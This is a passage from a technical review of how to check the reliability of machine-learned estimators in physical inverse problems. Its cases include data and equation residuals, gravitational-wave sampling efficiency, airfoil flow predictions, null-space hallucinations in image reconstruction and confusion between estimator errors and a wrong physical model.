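The cycle classifier trained in about a second and ResNet-50 in about 12 hours. ResNet-50 was more accurate at some noise levels. With Gaussian noise of 0.02, for example, its accuracy was 0.865 and the cycle classifier's was 0.739. However, ResNet-50's results for Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise are identical to three decimal places on every measure at every reported noise level. Two separate tests are unlikely to match this closely, so ResNet-50's salt-and-pepper figures may be an error, which makes the comparison between the two classifiers on that kind of noise doubtful.

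The first mismatch, the ordinary data residual, had poor accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise because its cut-off, chosen on Gaussian noise, was in the wrong place. The reported accuracy and average precision are consistent with a classifier that flagged all the corrupted images and about 73% of the ordinary ones. However, the AUROC was 1.000, which means that every corrupted image scored higher than every ordinary one, so a better cut-off would have separated them perfectly. Test results should therefore include separate measures of the ranking and of performance at the chosen cut-off, since a bad cut-off is much easier to fix than a bad ranking.

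The second experiment used three networks that increase image resolution, one each for anime drawings, microscope images and faces. The forward model averaged blocks of pixels, and the loop ran three times. For each network, a classifier was trained on 300 ordinary images and 400 with added noise. The test images came from all three classes, and the classifier was supposed to flag images from the two classes that its network did not specialise in.

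For the anime network, the method flagged 97.1% of the microscope images and 89.1% of the faces. Huang and colleagues report lower rates of 74.3% for the microscopy network and 80.9% for the face network. Each classifier correctly accepted more than 85% of images from its own network's class. The other two methods did worse on unfamiliar classes.

Both experiments show that a classifier trained on artificial corruption can recognise changes it wasn't trained on. They don't show how well it finds bad outputs, because the labels came from the noise level or the type of image. A face that the anime network enlarged well still counted as a case to flag. In the deblurring test, an image with noise of 0.009 counted as good and one with 0.010 as bad, although their errors would be nearly equal. The noise level is a reasonable substitute for error on average, since the measured error rose with it.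 The regression that predicted the network's error from the same five measurements is more direct evidence, but all its images came from one scene.

### Estimators that infer physical parameters

Newer work tests the idea on estimators that return a few physical quantities. In *Trusting the Inverse*, Villarreal Haro, Jelescu and colleagues (2026) estimated features of brain tissue, such as the radius and packing of nerve fibres, from diffusion MRI. They simulated the signals of 1,050 artificial pieces of tissue. For each new signal, their estimator finds the ten most similar simulated signals and averages the parameters of the corresponding tissues.

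The reliability index combines three scores. The first detects signals unlike any in the simulated set, the second measures how well the ten neighbours reproduce the signal, and the third measures how much the neighbours' parameters disagree. On simulated tissue with known parameters, the index had a rank correlation of −0.742 with the error. The sign is negative because a high index means a reliable estimate.

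This test rightly compares scores with true errors, but the figure measures the performance of the combination, not of the mismatch alone. The mismatch is also less strict than a data residual because it compares the measured signal with an average of existing simulations, whereas a data residual needs a new simulation of the estimated tissue. In real scans, 91% of the rat measurements and 73% of the human ones had an index above 0.5. Without the true tissue parameters, these percentages measure the acceptance rate, not accuracy.

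*Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues, 2026) proposed the mismatch as a measure of quality when inferring five control settings from the state of a fusion plasma. The method recovered all five with correlations above 0.97 on 152 simulations kept out of training. Those simulations cover the same ranges as the 608 used for training and validation, so they can't show how the mismatch responds to a shift in the data. The method also uses a learned forward model to search for the settings with the smallest mismatch, so a small mismatch is partly a result of the search.

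### Sampling efficiency in gravitational-wave astronomy

The most extensive use of a physical check on inferred parameters comes from gravitational-wave astronomy. When two black holes merge, detectors record a faint wave, and astronomers infer the masses, spins, distance and other properties of the pair. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used a network called DINGO that returns a spread of plausible answers, q(θ|d), for the data d. They drew many answers θ_i from it and gave each a weight:

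w_i = p(d|θ_i) p(θ_i) / q(θ_i|d)

Here p(θ_i) is the probability of the answer before seeing the data. The likelihood p(d|θ_i) measures the physical fit. For Gaussian noise it is proportional to exp(−S/2), where S is the squared data residual weighted by the noise. If the network's spread is exactly right, all the weights are equal. The sampling efficiency measures how close they are to being equal:

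ε = (Σw_i)² / (n Σw_i²)

Four samples with equal weights have an efficiency of 1. If their weights are 8, 1, 1 and 0, the efficiency is 0.38, and if one sample has all the weight, it is 0.25. The efficiency is a stricter test than the residual because it also checks whether the network gives each answer the right probability. If the network's answers are spread much too widely, the efficiency falls even when the best answers fit the data perfectly.

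Dax and colleagues analysed 42 real mergers with two waveform models, which are physical models of the wave that a merger produces. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one and 4.4% with the other. They also tried two deliberate failures:

- They gave DINGO a stretch of data that contained a burst of instrument noise and no signal. The efficiency was about 0.001%. With 100,000 samples, the usual number in the study, this is the lowest possible value, and it means that a single sample had nearly all the weight.
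- They adjusted random noise until the network gave almost the same answer as for GW150914, the first gravitational wave ever detected. The efficiency was 0.006%, against 1.48% for the real signal with the same network.

Several of the real events with low efficiency had known data problems. GW200129, for instance, had efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4% with the two waveform models. Its data contain a noise burst, and the orbit may have wobbled too strongly for either model to describe it well.

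These results show that the efficiency drops sharply in gross failures. There is less evidence that it ranks ordinary errors by size. Dax and colleagues compared the initial estimates for two events with results from a slow conventional method. The estimates deviated less for the event with an efficiency of 28.8% than for the one with 12.5%, but two events are too few to establish a ranking.

A low efficiency can also be a false alarm. The measure responds to errors in any combination of 15 parameters, so it may be low even if the distribution of each single parameter is accurate. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026), about a planned space-based detector, reports an efficiency of 0.05% in one case where the network's distributions for single parameters and pairs of parameters covered the correct ones well.

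The efficiency also depends on how hard the problem is. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, tested a newer version of DINGO on 1,000 simulated signals. The median efficiency was 26.9% with one detector, 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three. More detectors narrow the range of plausible answers, and a narrow distribution is harder for the network to match. A single threshold would flag more three-detector events even when the network is working normally, so each detector configuration needs its own threshold.

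On 48 real events, the new version had a median efficiency of 4.2%, or 5.2% after Kofler and colleagues excluded events that the assumed signal or noise model did not fit. They treat 1% as a practical threshold because, above it, meeting the standard requirement of 5,000 effective samples takes little computation. They also report that the 2022 study handled one factor in the likelihood incorrectly, which probably lowered its efficiencies. An error in the physical calculation can therefore make a good network look worse.

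Astronomers now use the measure routinely. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) required a minimum number of effective samples and used a slower method for events that fell short, usually because of noise bursts or low masses. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (November 2026) reported the same efficiency measure for inference with 21 parameters.

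### Tests on predicted wing flows

Jabbary and Ghanavati ran the most detailed tests of equation residuals. They used AirfRANS, a public set of about 1,000 simulations of steady, turbulent airflow around wing sections. They trained three kinds of network on 800 simulations, then ranked each network's predictions for 200 others, once by average residual and once by true error. None of the networks in this comparison had a learned correction.

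| Network | How it processes the flow | Training runs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | As waves on a regular grid | 3 | 0.40 |
| Transolver | By attention between groups of points | 5 | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNet | By exchanging information between neighbouring points | 3 | 0.85 |

The correlation was positive for all three networks, so the signal does not depend on one design. But a higher correlation does not mean a better network. MeshGraphNet's errors varied widely from case to case, which makes them easier to rank. The correlation for the Fourier network may be low partly because its training penalised the residual directly. Correlations also varied between training runs, from 0.51 to 0.67 for Transolver.

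For the average prediction of five Transolver networks, the residual identified the worst tenth of the 200 test cases with an AUROC of 0.871. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.61 (95% bootstrap interval 0.51 to 0.70). Rejecting the tenth of cases with the highest residuals achieved 67% of the possible improvement, and adding the ensemble spread to the score raised this to 91%.

The improvement was small in absolute terms because the predictions were already accurate. Their average relative error was 0.40%, and even rejecting the tenth with the largest errors would have lowered it only to about 0.35%. The test cases also came from the same range of conditions as the training cases. The AUROC of 0.871 therefore measures how well the alarm separated good predictions from slightly worse ones, and we can't assume it would be the same for failures outside that range.

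The residual was much less reliable for locating errors within a field. Cell by cell, its rank correlation with the error was 0.17. Averaging over patches of 16 × 16 cells raised the correlation to 0.32, and the averaged residual identified the worst regions with an AUROC of about 0.7. An engineer could use the residual to choose which predictions to re-examine, but a low residual in part of a field does not mean that the prediction is correct there.

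### Wing flows outside the training range

Jabbary and Ghanavati trained the Fourier network on one range of conditions and tested it on another. The rank correlation was 0.314 on unseen angles of attack (the tilt of the wing relative to the oncoming air) and 0.748 on unseen Reynolds numbers, which compare the flow's inertia with its viscosity. They ran these tests only on the Fourier network, the weakest of the three at ranking ordinary cases, so the results may not apply to a better network.

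The same kind of network had a correlation of only 0.397 on ordinary cases, and the correlation was slightly weaker on unseen angles. Jabbary and Ghanavati describe this result as a collapse of the signal, but the correlation changed more on unseen Reynolds numbers, where it rose to 0.748. A learned correction raised the correlation on unseen angles to 0.746.

Jabbary and Ghanavati next trained new Fourier networks on slow, smooth flow around circles, squares and rhombuses, then tested them on the largest bodies, which they had left out of training. The three training runs gave correlations of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.93, with an average of 0.77, and the bootstrap range for the highest did not overlap with the others. The runs used the same method and data, so chance differences in training had a large effect on how well the check worked. The test shows that the method works for another type of flow,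 but not that a network or threshold developed for wings would work on other shapes, because these networks were trained on the new flows.

In a third test, the team did change the shape without retraining, by giving a cylinder to a Transolver trained only on wings. The predicted flow was visibly wrong because the air did not stop at the cylinder's surface. Far from the body, the residual divided by the square of the wind speed was about seven times as high as for well-predicted wings. A threshold set on wing flows would probably have flagged this case.

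The cylinder test has only one shape and no reference solution, so it gives neither a correlation nor a detection rate. The residual was brightest in a ring around the cylinder, but a bright ring appears around any solid body, so it does not show where the prediction failed. The residual near the body was about 18 times the residual far away for the cylinder and about 23 times for the well-predicted wings used as a control. Only the overall level of the residual distinguished the cylinder from the wings.

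Jabbary and Ghanavati also measured how often their error intervals contained the true value. They repeated each prediction with random parts of the network switched off, a method called dropout, and based the interval widths on the spread of the results. They calibrated the intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time on ordinary cases, then used them without recalibration on cases with each of the two kinds of shift.

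| Quantity | Ordinary cases | Unseen Reynolds numbers | Unseen angles of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Vertical velocity | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| Pressure | 92% | 94% | 90% |

Coverage held on the shifted cases because the dropout spread grew and widened the intervals. The residual did not affect the interval widths, so coverage on unseen angles could stay near 90% even though the residual ranked the errors poorly. The conformal guarantee does not apply after a shift, so coverage may not hold under other changes.

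### Why the signal held under one shift and weakened under another

The errors that Jabbary and Ghanavati report for the Fourier network suggest some explanations. The table gives the mean squared error under each shift as a multiple of the error on ordinary cases. The comparison is approximate because the three tests used networks trained on different ranges.

| | Unseen Reynolds numbers | Unseen angles of attack |
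|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of residual with error | 0.748 | 0.314 |
| Horizontal velocity error | 4.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Vertical velocity error | 3.1 times | 3.4 times |
| Pressure error | 3.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Pressure error at the wing's surface | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |

The simplest explanation is the size of the errors. Larger errors stand out more above the residual floor, so they are easier to rank. Most of the velocity error is horizontal, and it grew nearly fivefold on unseen Reynolds numbers but hardly at all on unseen angles. Size can't explain everything, though, because Transolver's residual ranked errors better than the Fourier network's did, even though Transolver's squared error in horizontal velocity on ordinary cases was only about a 26th as large.

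The location of the errors may also matter. On unseen angles, the pressure error at the wing's surface grew 3.6-fold, twice as much as on unseen Reynolds numbers. The residual excludes the ring of cells that touches the wing, so it can't reflect errors there. A user could test this explanation by measuring the true error with and without the cells near the wing's surface and comparing how well each version correlates with the residual.

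The high correlation on unseen Reynolds numbers may be partly an effect of wind speed. For a wing of fixed length in ordinary air, a higher Reynolds number means faster air. Faster air raises both the momentum residual and the error in metres per second, even if the relative error stays the same. If both quantities were left in physical units, they would rise together for this reason alone. Making them dimensionless before ranking them would remove the effect.

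The smooth-flow test suggests that the accuracy of the equations matters too. Jabbary and Ghanavati say the signal may be stronger in this test because smooth flows have no turbulence, so the residual needs no approximate turbulence model.

A shift can introduce errors that a warning signal misses. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) tested a different kind of signal, which measures how much a prediction changes when the model takes steps of a different length and also needs no ground truth. Across 54 combinations of environment, prediction length and shift, the signal's median AUROC was 0.76. In one environment, the AUROC rose towards 1 under shift because the failures became very distinct from the successes. It fell below chance, to 0.44, in only one combination, a bouncing ball with bounciness and gravity far outside the training range. The errors there came mainly from miscounting collisions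 with the walls, and changing the step length did not reveal them.

A larger shift can therefore make errors easier or harder to detect, depending on the kind of error it causes. The user can find out which kind because the test cases have known answers. The residual of the true answer is the floor, r*. Subtracting it from the residual of the estimate, r, leaves the part caused by the error, r − r*.

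If r* varies a lot from case to case, that variation is distorting the ranking, and a finer grid, a more accurate physical model or separate thresholds may help. If r − r* stays small while the true error is large, the errors lie in directions that barely affect the residual. No threshold will then separate these estimates from good ones, and the user needs new measurements or a different check.

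## Wrong estimates that pass the check

A wrong estimate can predict the same readings as the right one, and a wrong field can satisfy the same equations. Some of these errors come from the limits of the instruments or equations, and others from how the estimator was trained.

### Different answers that fit the same readings

Suppose the wind at the gas site changes so that all three sensors respond equally to both leaks, as sensor 3 already did. They then measure only the total, so every split of 20 between the two leaks leaves the same residual.

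The null space is the set of errors that leave the residual unchanged. In this layout, it contains every error that overestimates one leak and underestimates the other by the same amount. Averaging more readings helped in the original layout, but it can't reveal these errors, and neither can adding sensors that respond in the same way.

A better estimator can't solve this problem. Strengths of (20, 0) and (0, 20) are 28.3 apart and fit the readings equally well, so any single answer must be at least 14.1 from one of them. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, give the general rule that every method's worst-case error is at least half the distance between the two most distant plausible answers that fit the measurement. Only better measurements or more knowledge of which answers are plausible can lower this limit.

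The check on predicted airflow also has an exact null space. The flow equations contain only pressure differences, so adding a constant to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged, as Jabbary and Ghanavati point out. Their boundary terms, which test only the velocity, can't detect the offset either. The offset doesn't affect the lift, since a uniform pressure pushes equally on all sides of the wing, but it would give the wrong load on a panel with a different pressure behind it. One trusted pressure value, such as the known pressure far upstream, is enough to reveal the offset.

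The check also cannot detect some viscosity errors. In each cell, the estimator predicts four quantities but the check computes only three residuals, so some combinations of small errors must cancel. For instance, the momentum residuals contain the viscosity multiplied by ∇²u or ∇²v. Where both are zero, the viscosity can take any value without changing the residuals.

The grid calculation can add null directions that the equations don't have. A central difference compares the two neighbours of a cell, so a pressure error of +1, −1, +1, −1 in successive cells has a computed slope of zero. Computing the slope from adjacent cells instead would reveal the error.

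### Convincing false detail in images

In medical imaging, null-space errors can look like real anatomy. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain how this happens ("kernel" is another name for the null space). Let x be an image and d a detail that the measurements don't record, so that Ad = 0. Then

A(x + d) = Ax

The image with the detail and the image without it produce the same measurements, so a method that correctly restores the detail when it is present must also insert it when it is absent. Much the same happens if the detail's contribution to the measurements, Ad, is nonzero but smaller than the noise.

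One demonstration used a brain scan and a network that received a fifth of the usual MRI measurements. The network accurately reconstructed a scan with an added Mickey Mouse figure and thumb. When both details were removed from the scan, the network still put in the Mickey Mouse, but not the thumb. According to the accompanying theorem, the outcome depends on how strongly each detail affects the measurements. The example is artificial, but the argument applies to any reconstruction method, including those that don't use machine learning. The method can also be completely stable, so adding a little noise to the input and checking whether the output changes may not reveal the error.

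Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a reconstruction's residual is at most the noise level ε, any false detail in it changes the measurements by at most 2ε. This is because the real measurements are within ε of what the true image would produce and within ε of what the reconstruction would produce, so those two are at most 2ε apart.

Iagaru and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge small, blurred images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. A network trained without noise produced no false digits in the first 100 test images. Networks trained with noise did produce them, and the problem was worse at the higher noise level. Every output of the noise-trained networks matched its input to within the noise, so a residual check would have passed them all. For two of the false digits, they ran the network on 50 further noisy inputs, and every output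 was closer to the false digit than to the true one.

They propose a test that a radiologist could apply to a suspicious part of a scan:

1. Take a detail that would matter, such as a cyst, from another image. Let d be the change that would put it into the reconstruction.
2. Keep only the part of d that the measurements can't detect, d − A⁺Ad, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A.
3. Add this part to the reconstruction, blend the edges and look at the result.

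If the new image is realistic and shows the cyst, the measurements fit a patient with a cyst as well as one without, so the scan can't show which is true. If step 2 has removed the cyst, the method treats its absence as trustworthy. To test whether a detail in the reconstruction could be false, the same steps can be run with that detail replaced by plain tissue.

The test needs a linear forward model and an expert to judge realism. Step 2 removes details that have even a tiny effect on the measurements, including effects far below the noise, so the test can give false reassurance. For a blurring operation with no exact null space, step 2 would remove everything. A safer version keeps the parts of d whose effect is too small to stand out from the noise.

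For nonlinear forward models, Iagaru and colleagues suggest searching a library of known images for those whose simulated measurements match the real ones to within the noise. If two matches differ in a way that matters, no method can reliably choose between them from the measurements alone. Finding no match proves little, and matches were rare in a large collection of MRI scans.

### The right equations for the wrong problem

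An equation usually has many solutions, and the boundary conditions determine which one is correct. The steady temperature u along a uniform metal rod satisfies u″ = 0. If one end is at 0 degrees and the other at 100, the temperature rises in a straight line between them. But a constant 50 degrees also satisfies the equation, and so does a straight line from 20 to 60. Both have an equation residual of zero, and only the temperatures at the ends show that they are wrong. The estimate of a uniform stream, as if the wing were not there, is wrong in the same way.

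An estimate that correctly solves a slightly different problem is harder to catch. Suppose an engineer asks for the flow when the wind meets a symmetric wing at 10 degrees, and the estimator returns the correct flow for 8 degrees. The estimated flow satisfies the equations, and the air stops at the wing's surface. The only mismatch is at the outer edge of the grid, where the wind direction is off by 2 degrees. This mismatch is about 3.5% of the wind speed, but the lift is about 20% too low. An average over the whole grid could easily hide the mismatch, so the boundary residual should have its own threshold.

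Checks on predicted videos have a similar weakness. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) describes a check for models that predict the results of a robot's actions. The check compares the actions implied by the model with the frames the model generates, and it passes a video in which nothing moves.

A swap test, which scores the correct solution for one case against the boundary conditions of another, can reveal these failures before the check is used. If the solution passes, the check can't distinguish the two cases. A uniform field and the average of the training fields are also worth testing, since an estimator that has learned little about individual cases may return roughly that average.

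### Changes that the instruments don't record

An estimator can be accurate even in the null space, because training data can supply information that the measurements lack. If the two leaks were always equally strong in training, an estimator with three identical sensors learns to assign half of the total to each leak. Its estimates are accurate only while the leaks stay equal. If a crew repairs leak 2 while leak 1 grows to 20, the readings stay at 20 and the estimator still returns (10, 10). The error rises from zero to 14.1, but the residual stays at its floor.

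A new leak downwind of every sensor has the same effect. No reading changes, so the estimate stays the same and the reported total is too low.

Comparing estimates from different subsets of the measurements doesn't solve this. In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) use disagreement between such estimates as a warning of distribution shift. They acknowledge that the warning can't work if the unusual part of an image doesn't contribute to the measurements. If Ad = 0, every row of A gives zero when multiplied by d, so no subset of the measurements depends on d. The estimates can therefore agree perfectly while all missing d. Withheld measurements fail for the same reason if they don't depend on d.

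A developer can test how much an answer depends on the training data by training a second estimator on data with a different pattern, such as leaks of unequal strength. If the two estimators give different answers that fit the readings equally well, the difference comes from the training data, and the developer can't tell from the readings which answer is closer to the truth.

### Estimators trained to reduce the residual

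Developers often add the residual to the training loss, hoping to make predictions more physically realistic. This can improve the estimates but also weaken the check.

In the original leak problem, suppose a typical error has a length of 1 in the direction that raises both leaks and 1 in the direction that moves strength between them. Without noise, its residual has a length of 2.37. Training against the residual mainly reduces the first part of the error, because that part affects the residual far more. If it falls to 0.05 and the other part stays at 1, the residual falls 15-fold, to 0.155, but the error falls only from 1.41 to 1.00. The check can hardly detect the remaining error.

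Jabbary and Ghanavati's results fit this pattern. The rank correlation between residual and error was 0.397 when they trained the Fourier network with a penalty on the equation residual, and 0.605 when they trained it without the penalty. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the difference was much larger than the variation between runs.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because removing the penalty also changed the errors. The mean squared error fell by 43% for horizontal velocity and by 20% for pressure, while the pressure error at the wing's surface doubled. Smaller errors are usually harder to rank, so their size alone doesn't explain the higher correlation. But ranking also depends on how much the errors vary from case to case, which averages don't show.

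The correlation can depend heavily on the errors themselves, so a stronger warning signal can come with a worse estimator. In the same network, adding a learned correction raised the correlation from 0.397 to 0.827 but more than doubled the mean squared error in vertical velocity and raised the pressure error by 57%.

The residual still had some use after the penalty, since 0.397 is well above zero. It is unclear whether a more accurate network would show the same drop. A cleaner experiment would compare two networks with similar errors and score them with a second residual that neither was trained on.

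In their work on fusion plasmas, Diaw and colleagues used a different kind of check in training. They trained the forward network together with a second network that infers the control settings, and added a penalty when a round trip through both failed to return the original settings. To measure self-consistency, they varied each setting in turn and calculated how well the round trip recovered it, with 1 as a perfect score.

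| Weight of the round-trip penalty | Self-consistency | Forward network's test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.0288 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.0272 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0274 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.0287 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0266 |

The penalty raised self-consistency from 0.59 to 0.99 without making the predictions worse. It is doubtful whether it made them better, because the team trained only one pair of networks at each weight and results vary between runs. At a weight of 0.1, self-consistency had risen by two thirds but the test error was practically the same as without the penalty, so self-consistency is a poor guide to accuracy here.

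Two networks can agree because their errors cancel. If the forward network adds 5 degrees to every temperature and the second network subtracts 5 before inferring the settings, the round trip reproduces its input exactly. Diaw and colleagues describe the gain as a property of the jointly trained pair and say it doesn't show that the forward network has become easier to invert. Both networks also trained on simulations with known settings, which discourages cancelling errors within the training range but not outside it. To work as an alarm, the mismatch must still identify wrong settings after this training, and the table doesn't show whether it can.

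Conversely, estimates can be accurate but physically inconsistent. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, tested networks that predict a radar signal from recordings of a person walking. Removing the part of one network that relates different moments in time raised its average error by only 3%, but its correlation with the frequency shifts expected from the person's speed fell from 0.93 to 0.30.

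### Agreement with itself and agreement with evidence

Mehta and Baviskar compared a self-consistency check directly with one that uses outside evidence. Their models predict how far an object slides when something strikes it at various speeds. A simulator gives the logarithm of the distance, f(v, m, μ), for speed v, mass m and friction μ. The self-consistency check takes five predicted distances d̂_k and looks for the one mass and friction that fit them best, by minimising

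Σ_k [f(v_k, m, μ) − log d̂_k]²

A small remaining mismatch means all five predictions describe the same object, but that object may not be the one on the table. The second check therefore adds two observed pushes of the actual object to the sum and fits the predictions and observations together.

They first tested an artificial model that ignored the object and always predicted a typical slide. Its average self-consistency mismatch was 0.006, nearly the same as the 0.005 for perfect predictions. When the two observed pushes were included, the mismatch was 0.165 for this model and 0.006 for perfect predictions. The AUROC for distinguishing this model from a perfect one rose from 0.70 to 1.00.

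They then adapted V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that learns to predict video, and tested it on 300 simulated objects. Across objects, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth when it received observed pushes of the right object, and 0.05 when it received pushes of a different object. The self-consistency mismatch was lower with the right pushes than with the wrong ones for 52% of objects, close to chance. The mismatch that included outside evidence was lower with the right pushes for 73%.

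For the other 27% of objects, the wrong evidence scored at least as well, so the second check is not decisive for a single object. It was better at measuring the size of the error, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.99 in the two conditions, compared with 0.33 and 0.12 for self-consistency. The check depends on a suitable simulator and accurate distance readings. In the test with the artificial model, adding substantial noise to those readings lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.78.

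The data residual is outside evidence in this sense because it compares the estimate with the instrument readings. Later passes through a repeated cycle are not outside evidence because they use only simulated readings. An equation residual uses a known physical law but no observation of the particular case. Even a check against outside evidence assumes that nobody has falsified the data. An attacker may be able to produce false data that is consistent with the physics, so the check does not guarantee security.

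### Finding the gaps and closing them

The most direct way to find undetectable errors is to look for the singular vectors with small singular values in L, the matrix that links errors to residuals. The user first scales the readings by their noise and the unknowns by the largest tolerable errors. With three sensors and a 5% false alarm rate, the check then catches an error at the tolerable limit at least 80% of the time only if the singular value for that error's direction is at least 3.3.

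These weak patterns are often easy to interpret. For example, one may represent a shift in strength from one leak to the other. For an image or a flow field, the user can plot the vector as a map.

The next step is to find out whether the estimator actually makes such errors. For test cases with known errors e, calculate

share of error in weak directions = Σ (v_i·e)² / ‖e‖²

where the sum runs over the weak singular vectors v_i, each of length 1. The share is 0 for the estimate (8, 8) and 1 for (12, 8). If it is high in most bad cases, the check will miss many of them. For large fields, where computing the vectors takes too long, the user can add realistic errors to reference solutions and see which ones pass.

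Singular vectors describe only small errors around one estimate. If the forward model is F(x) = x² and the reading is 9, the slope at x = 3 is large, so the check easily detects small errors there. But x = −3 fits the reading equally well. For nonlinear models, it is therefore worth repeating the analysis at several estimates and searching for other answers that fit, starting from widely separated points.

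A user who knows the weak patterns can add a measurement that responds to them. For a weak vector v, the best measurement is the one with the largest |a·v|/σ, where a is the row it would add to the forward model and σ is its noise. Suppose the gas site has three identical sensors, and the operator adds a fourth near leak 1 that reads s1 + 0.2 s2. It would read 12 for strengths of (10, 10), 16 for (15, 5) and 20 for (20, 0). With noise of 0.1, these differences are easy to detect. A change in the wind can also help, without new equipment, because the same sensors then respond to the leaks in different proportions. In the pushing experiments, many combinations of mass and friction fit a single push, but pushes at different speeds narrow them down.

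Developers who train on a residual should reserve another one for the alarm. They can leave some sensors out of both the estimator's inputs and the training penalty, and use them only for the alarm. For airflow, they might penalise the continuity residual in training and use the momentum residuals for the alarm. The reserved residual must test something that training did not. If training penalises the continuity residual, the balance of air entering and leaving a large box is not a suitable check. That balance follows from the continuity equation in the cells inside the box, so training on one tends to reduce both.

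The developers must also not use the reserved residual to choose between trained versions, because that would favour versions whose errors it can't detect. After retraining, they should set the alarm threshold again and repeat the test on cases with known errors, since both the typical residual and its relation to the error may have changed.

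## Telling a failing estimator from a wrong physical model

Retraining the estimator fixes the problem only if the estimator caused the alarm. A faulty sensor, or a forward model that no longer describes the site, can raise the residual just as much, so the size of the residual doesn't show which of the three is the cause.

### Identical residuals from different faults

Suppose sensor 3 in the original leak layout develops a 5% gain error and reports 21.0 instead of 20.0. The reading predicted from the correct estimate, (10, 10), then differs from the sensor's by 1.0, which is ten standard deviations of the noise. The estimate's score averages 103, far above the 5% threshold of 7.81, so the check flags the estimate even though it is correct.

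Write F_real for the real behaviour of the site and its instruments. The residual is then the sum of three parts:

r = noise + [F_real(x) − F(x)] + [F(x) − F(x̂)]

The first bracket is the error of the physical model, counting instrument faults as part of it. The second is the effect of the estimator's error. The user sees only the total, and very different faults can produce the same total:

- The leaks have strength 10 and the estimator returns (8, 8). In the original example, this left a residual of 3.9 at every sensor.
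- The estimator correctly returns (10, 10), but methane drifting in from a neighbouring site raises every reading by 3.9. The residual is again 3.9 at every sensor.

No calculation on these three numbers can separate the two cases. For example, refitting the leak strengths by least squares raises each strength by about 2 in both cases and lowers the score to 2.7, which passes. This corrects a bad estimate to about (10, 10) in the first case, but changes a correct estimate to (12, 12) in the second.

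### Wrong physics that leaves no residual

An error in the physical model can also go undetected because the estimate compensates for it. If the wind is lighter than the forward model assumes, the gas is less diluted and the readings are higher. If every reading is 10% higher, the sensors read 20.9, 20.9 and 22.0 for true leak strengths of (10, 10), and an estimator trained on the forward model's simulations returns (11, 11). Those strengths reproduce the readings exactly, so the residual contains only noise, but both estimates are 10% too high. Averaging 100 readings per sensor would cut the noise tenfold but leave this error unchanged.

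Statisticians have long had this problem when fitting computer models to experiments. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) distinguishes mismatch caused by simplified physics from mismatch caused by wrong parameter values, and suggests that the true values are hard to identify because the two are entangled. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) calls the fitted values "pseudo-true". The uncertainty range around a pseudo-true value describes how well the data determine that value, but not how far it is from the real one. According to *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018), treating all of the mismatch as measurement noise gives biased and overconfident results.

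The size of the bias depends on how wrong the physics is. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) simulated blood pressure with one model and fitted a simpler model to the results. The bias in the fitted resistance of the blood vessels grew as the difference between the two models increased. Adding a term for the simpler model's error gave reasonable uncertainty ranges throughout.

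When fitting partly absorbs a model's error, the remaining residual is small, and a loose threshold will miss the error. In one of Kazlauskaite's tests, a diffusion model used the wrong formula for how diffusivity varies in space. After fitting, the remaining model error was 0.57 times the noise level, which made the total residual about 1.15 times the noise. A common rule that allows residuals up to 1.5 times the noise accepted the model in every run. Yet the model's prediction near one boundary was off by 15.3%, its average over the region near that boundary was off by 7.8%, and more data didn't reduce these errors. A calibrated chi-squared test on all 501 readings rejected the model every time. The running score for residual patterns rejected it after a median of about 45 readings.

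### When the noise level hides the fault

Users who don't know the noise level often estimate it from the residuals of the fit, and this can hide a fault entirely. With m readings and k fitted unknowns, the usual estimate is

σ̂² = ‖r‖² / (m − k)

Dividing the squared residual by this value always gives m − k, the average score expected from a correct model. In the gain-error example, the best fit leaves a residual of length 0.80, so the estimated noise level is 0.80 instead of 0.1. The score is then 1, and the gain error is mistaken for noise.

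Grozavescu and Girolami studied this effect in *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), using models that build a field from a limited set of patterns. As they increased the part of the true field that those patterns could not represent, the share of the field inside the model's uncertainty ranges fell from 85% to 33%, while the corresponding share of measurements changed by only two percentage points. Fixing the noise at its true value made the problem visible again but did not improve the field estimates. A user can get an independent value for the noise from the instrument's specification, repeated readings or a recording with no signal.

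If none of these is available, many cases from the same set-up can help. Grozavescu and Girolami keep only the part of each measurement that no combination of the model's patterns can explain. They compute its covariance over all the cases and compare the eigenvalues λ_j, which are the variances in p independent directions:

U = (1/p) Σ (λ_j/λ̄ − 1)²

Here λ̄ is the average eigenvalue. Uncorrelated noise has equal variance in every direction, so U is near zero when there are many cases. Missing physics usually adds variance in only a few directions, which raises U. For example, eigenvalues of 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give U = 1.92. Multiplying all the residuals by a constant leaves U unchanged, so the test can be run without knowing the noise level.

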